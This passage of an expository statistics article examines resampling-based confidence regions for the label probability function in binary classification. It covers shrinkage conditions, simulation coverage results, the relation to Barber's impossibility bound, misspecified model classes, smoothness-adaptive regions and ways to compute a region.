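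The proof gives conservative values for the constants C and λ. For a distance of 0.1 in π, the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 10¹⁶, even for a class with one or two parameters. The theorem therefore establishes that the regions shrink, but it does not help a user choose a sample size.

Uniform shrinkage requires the class to have a finite *pseudo-dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs, each paired with a threshold, for which functions in the class can lie above or below the thresholds in every possible pattern. Constant functions have pseudo-dimension 1, because no constant can be above 0.5 at one input and below 0.5 at another. The class of all functions has infinite pseudo-dimension. Neural networks of a fixed size have a finite pseudo-dimension, but the known bounds can be very large. For a network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and 121 parameters, the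 bound that Tamás and Csáji cite is well over a million.

The nearest-neighbour version needs no such limit, and its class can include every possible function. The number of neighbours must grow faster than √n but slower than n. For example, n^0.75 gives 1,000 neighbours for 10,000 examples. Any given false function then appears in only finitely many of the regions as n grows. The 2019 paper proved this for inputs with a density on a bounded region, and the later paper requires neither the density nor the bounded region.

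This second guarantee is much weaker because it concerns one function at a time. The sample size at which a false function leaves the region depends on the function, and many false functions remain at any given n.

### Simulations

Tamás and Csáji checked the coverage on a problem with one input and a logistic label probability, π(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), using logistic functions with any slope and intercept as candidates. They compared three resampled regions with the standard confidence ellipsoid, which is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate and is valid only in the limit of large samples. The resampled regions used nearest neighbours, maximum likelihood, and a least-squares fit of the logistic curve (empirical risk minimisation).

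Each coverage figure in the table comes from 30,000 simulated datasets, with a target of 95% and m = 20. (The paper prints q = 1, but its formula requires q = 19 for 95%.) Within each class, the inputs are normally distributed in the first three rows and spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the last three.

| Inputs | n | Ellipsoid | Nearest neighbours | Maximum likelihood | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
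| Normal | 20 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Normal | 50 | 96.2% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Normal | 100 | 95.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Uniform | 20 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Uniform | 50 | 96.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| Uniform | 100 | 95.6% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |

If true coverage is 95%, coverage measured over 30,000 trials has a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points, so the resampled figures fit the theorem. The ellipsoid's coverage is above 95% in small samples and approaches 95% as n grows.

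The ellipsoid's errors in this table are on the safe side, so they do not show it failing. They would matter more if the ellipsoid were also larger than necessary, but the experiment did not measure size, because each trial tested only the true function and never computed a region. The paper plots regions for one dataset of 500 examples with m = 40. The maximum likelihood and least squares regions looked comparable to the ellipsoid, and the nearest-neighbour region was larger because it does not use the logistic shape.

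### Why this does not contradict Barber's bound

Barber proved that distribution-free intervals for π(x) stay long at every sample size if inputs never repeat and labels are noisy. Tamás and Csáji acknowledge that this appears to conflict with their result. They explain that they test whole functions and measure the regions by average squared distance, which does not control the value at any single input.

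This is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Barber's intervals are also allowed to fail on some inputs. Suppose every function in a 95% region lies within 0.05 of some central function. Each can differ from the centre by more than 0.16 on at most 10% of inputs, since 0.16² × 0.1 is more than 0.05². The centre plus or minus 0.16 would therefore contain π(x) for at least 85% of new inputs. If the regions were valid for every distribution and kept shrinking, these intervals would shrink too, which would contradict Barber's theorem.

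The two results are compatible only because the shrinking regions are not valid for every distribution. The version with empirical risk minimisation assumes that π belongs to a class of limited complexity, meaning one with finite pseudo-dimension. Barber's proof relies on jagged functions, whose values at neighbouring inputs are unrelated, and such a class excludes most of them.

The nearest-neighbour version can allow every function, and its regions then don't shrink as a whole. A candidate function can memorise the data by equalling 1 at every observed input with label 1 and 0 at every observed input with label 0, with arbitrary values elsewhere. Labels simulated from it always match the real ones, so all m distances are tied, and the random tie-breaker keeps the candidate with probability q/m. This happens at every sample size and with any estimation method.

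When inputs never repeat, the observed inputs have probability zero, so the memorising functions in a 95% region can disagree completely about a new patient, with some giving a risk of 0 and others a risk of 1. An interval built from the whole region would run from 0 to 1 about 95% of the time and be empty or shorter otherwise, which is hardly better than the trivial procedure. The theorem about nearest neighbours still holds, because it covers only functions fixed in advance, and the memorising functions change with each new example.

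No test that is valid for every probability function can guarantee a confidence region that shrinks as the sample grows. As in Barber's proof, if inputs never repeat, fair coin tosses look the same as data from a jagged function that gives each tiny patch of inputs a fixed label at random. A 95% region must therefore contain, with probability at least 95%, a function of this kind that agrees with the observed labels. It must also contain the constant 0.5 with the same probability, so it contains both at least 90% of the time. The two functions differ by 0.5 at every input, whatever the sample size.

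### What the assumption about the class contributes

A user who restricts the class of functions gets regions that shrink, but loses the guarantee if π lies outside the class, and the region may give no sign of this. Suppose there are equal numbers of women, who have a 20% risk of illness, and men, who have an 80% risk, and the user considers only constant functions. About half of the patients fall ill, so with 10,000 patients the region contains constants within about one percentage point of 50%. The region would look the same if everyone had a 50% risk, but here every function in it is wrong by about 30 points for every patient.

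Changing the estimation method can reveal the error. If sex is among the inputs and the test uses nearest neighbours, the estimate from the real labels is close to 20% for women and 80% for men, while labels simulated from a constant give nearly constant estimates. For every constant, the distance is then larger for the real data than for any simulated data set, so the region is empty. If the model class is right, a 95% region is empty at most 5% of the time, so an empty region is good evidence that the class is wrong.

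Tamás and Csáji call their regions distribution-free. This is accurate when the class contains all possible functions, since the coverage then holds for any distribution of inputs and labels. With a restricted class, the coverage still holds for any distribution of inputs, but only if π belongs to the class. A logistic class makes the same assumption about π as ordinary logistic regression, but gives coverage that is exact in small samples instead of approximate. The 2019 paper's term, "semi-parametric", describes this better. By the standard used for prediction sets, where a bad model can make the sets larger but never invalidates their coverage, the regions that shrink uniformly are not distribution-free.

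Smoothness is another way to restrict π, and it can be weakened gradually. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness*, build regions that are valid for all functions with at least a chosen smoothness s. They measure size by squared distance averaged evenly over a d-dimensional cube of inputs. If π is at least twice as smooth as the minimum, the region's size is of the order

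n^(−2s/(4s+d)).

Smoothness beyond that does not make the region smaller unless the user also rules out rough functions that lie very close to smooth ones. The table compares this rate with the interval widths given earlier for a single input, again for a million examples and one input dimension, ignoring constants.

| Minimum smoothness s | Interval at a single input | Region for the whole function |
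|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

So measuring by average squared distance helps by more than half in the first two rows, but this advantage fades as the assumption weakens. In the limit where s reaches zero, neither the interval nor the region shrinks.

These regions also require the user to know a bound on the size of the function's fluctuations and upper and lower limits on the density of the inputs, and their coverage reaches its target only as n grows. An earlier construction, in Mukherjee and Sen's *Optimal Adaptive Inference in Random Design Binary Regression* (2015), also required the density to be more than twice as smooth as π. Aronow and Lopatto show that this condition is unnecessary. Their method never estimates the density, so the density can jump or oscillate at any scale within its limits.

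### Computing a region from a membership test

The resampling method only tests whether a given candidate belongs to the region and gives no formula for the region's shape. The published plots come from testing candidates on a fine grid. A logistic curve with one input has two parameters, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 candidates. With m = 40, each candidate needs 39 fits to simulated labels, or 390,000 in total. With ten parameters, even ten values of each would make ten billion candidates. If the class can't be described by finitely many parameters, the user can test any proposed function but can't list the functions in the region.

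Several shortcuts make a single test cheaper:

- **Reusing random numbers.** Tamás and Csáji draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each observed input and each simulated dataset, and use it for every candidate. The simulated label is 1 if the number is below the candidate's value. For 500 examples and m = 40, this takes 19,500 numbers however many candidates the user tests.
- **Reusing neighbours.** All the datasets have the same inputs, so the nearest neighbours are the same too, and each new estimate is just an average of labels.
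- **Skipping the fits.** One version in the 2019 paper computes the gaps between the labels and the candidate's values, and weights them by a fixed table of similarities between inputs. It needs no estimate of π. In an experiment with 500 examples, 50 datasets and a 90% target, it gave the smallest region of the three methods compared.

No known efficient method always finds the best least-squares fit for a neural network. Tamás and Csáji point out that approximate fits do not affect the exact coverage, because the test treats the real and simulated datasets alike. But the proof of uniform shrinkage assumes the best fit, so a poor training method could leave the region large.

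Most users would want a range for a particular patient's risk. Finding it requires the largest and smallest values at the patient's features x among all functions in the region. Whether a candidate function is in the region depends on a rank, which changes in jumps as the candidate changes, so ordinary optimisation methods have no gradient to use. A grid search can miss accepted candidates between grid points, which may make the range too narrow.

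Testing a single candidate probability function is much easier than computing the whole region. For example, a hospital can check whether a published risk model fits its own patients with only one test. *Exact Distribution-Free Hypothesis Tests for the Regression Function of Binary Classification* (Tamás and Csáji, 2021) studies this use. If the published probabilities are exactly right, the test rejects them with probability exactly 1 − q/m. If they are wrong, the probability of accepting them goes to zero as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the error. Acceptance at a hospital with few patients would therefore be weak evidence that the model is right.
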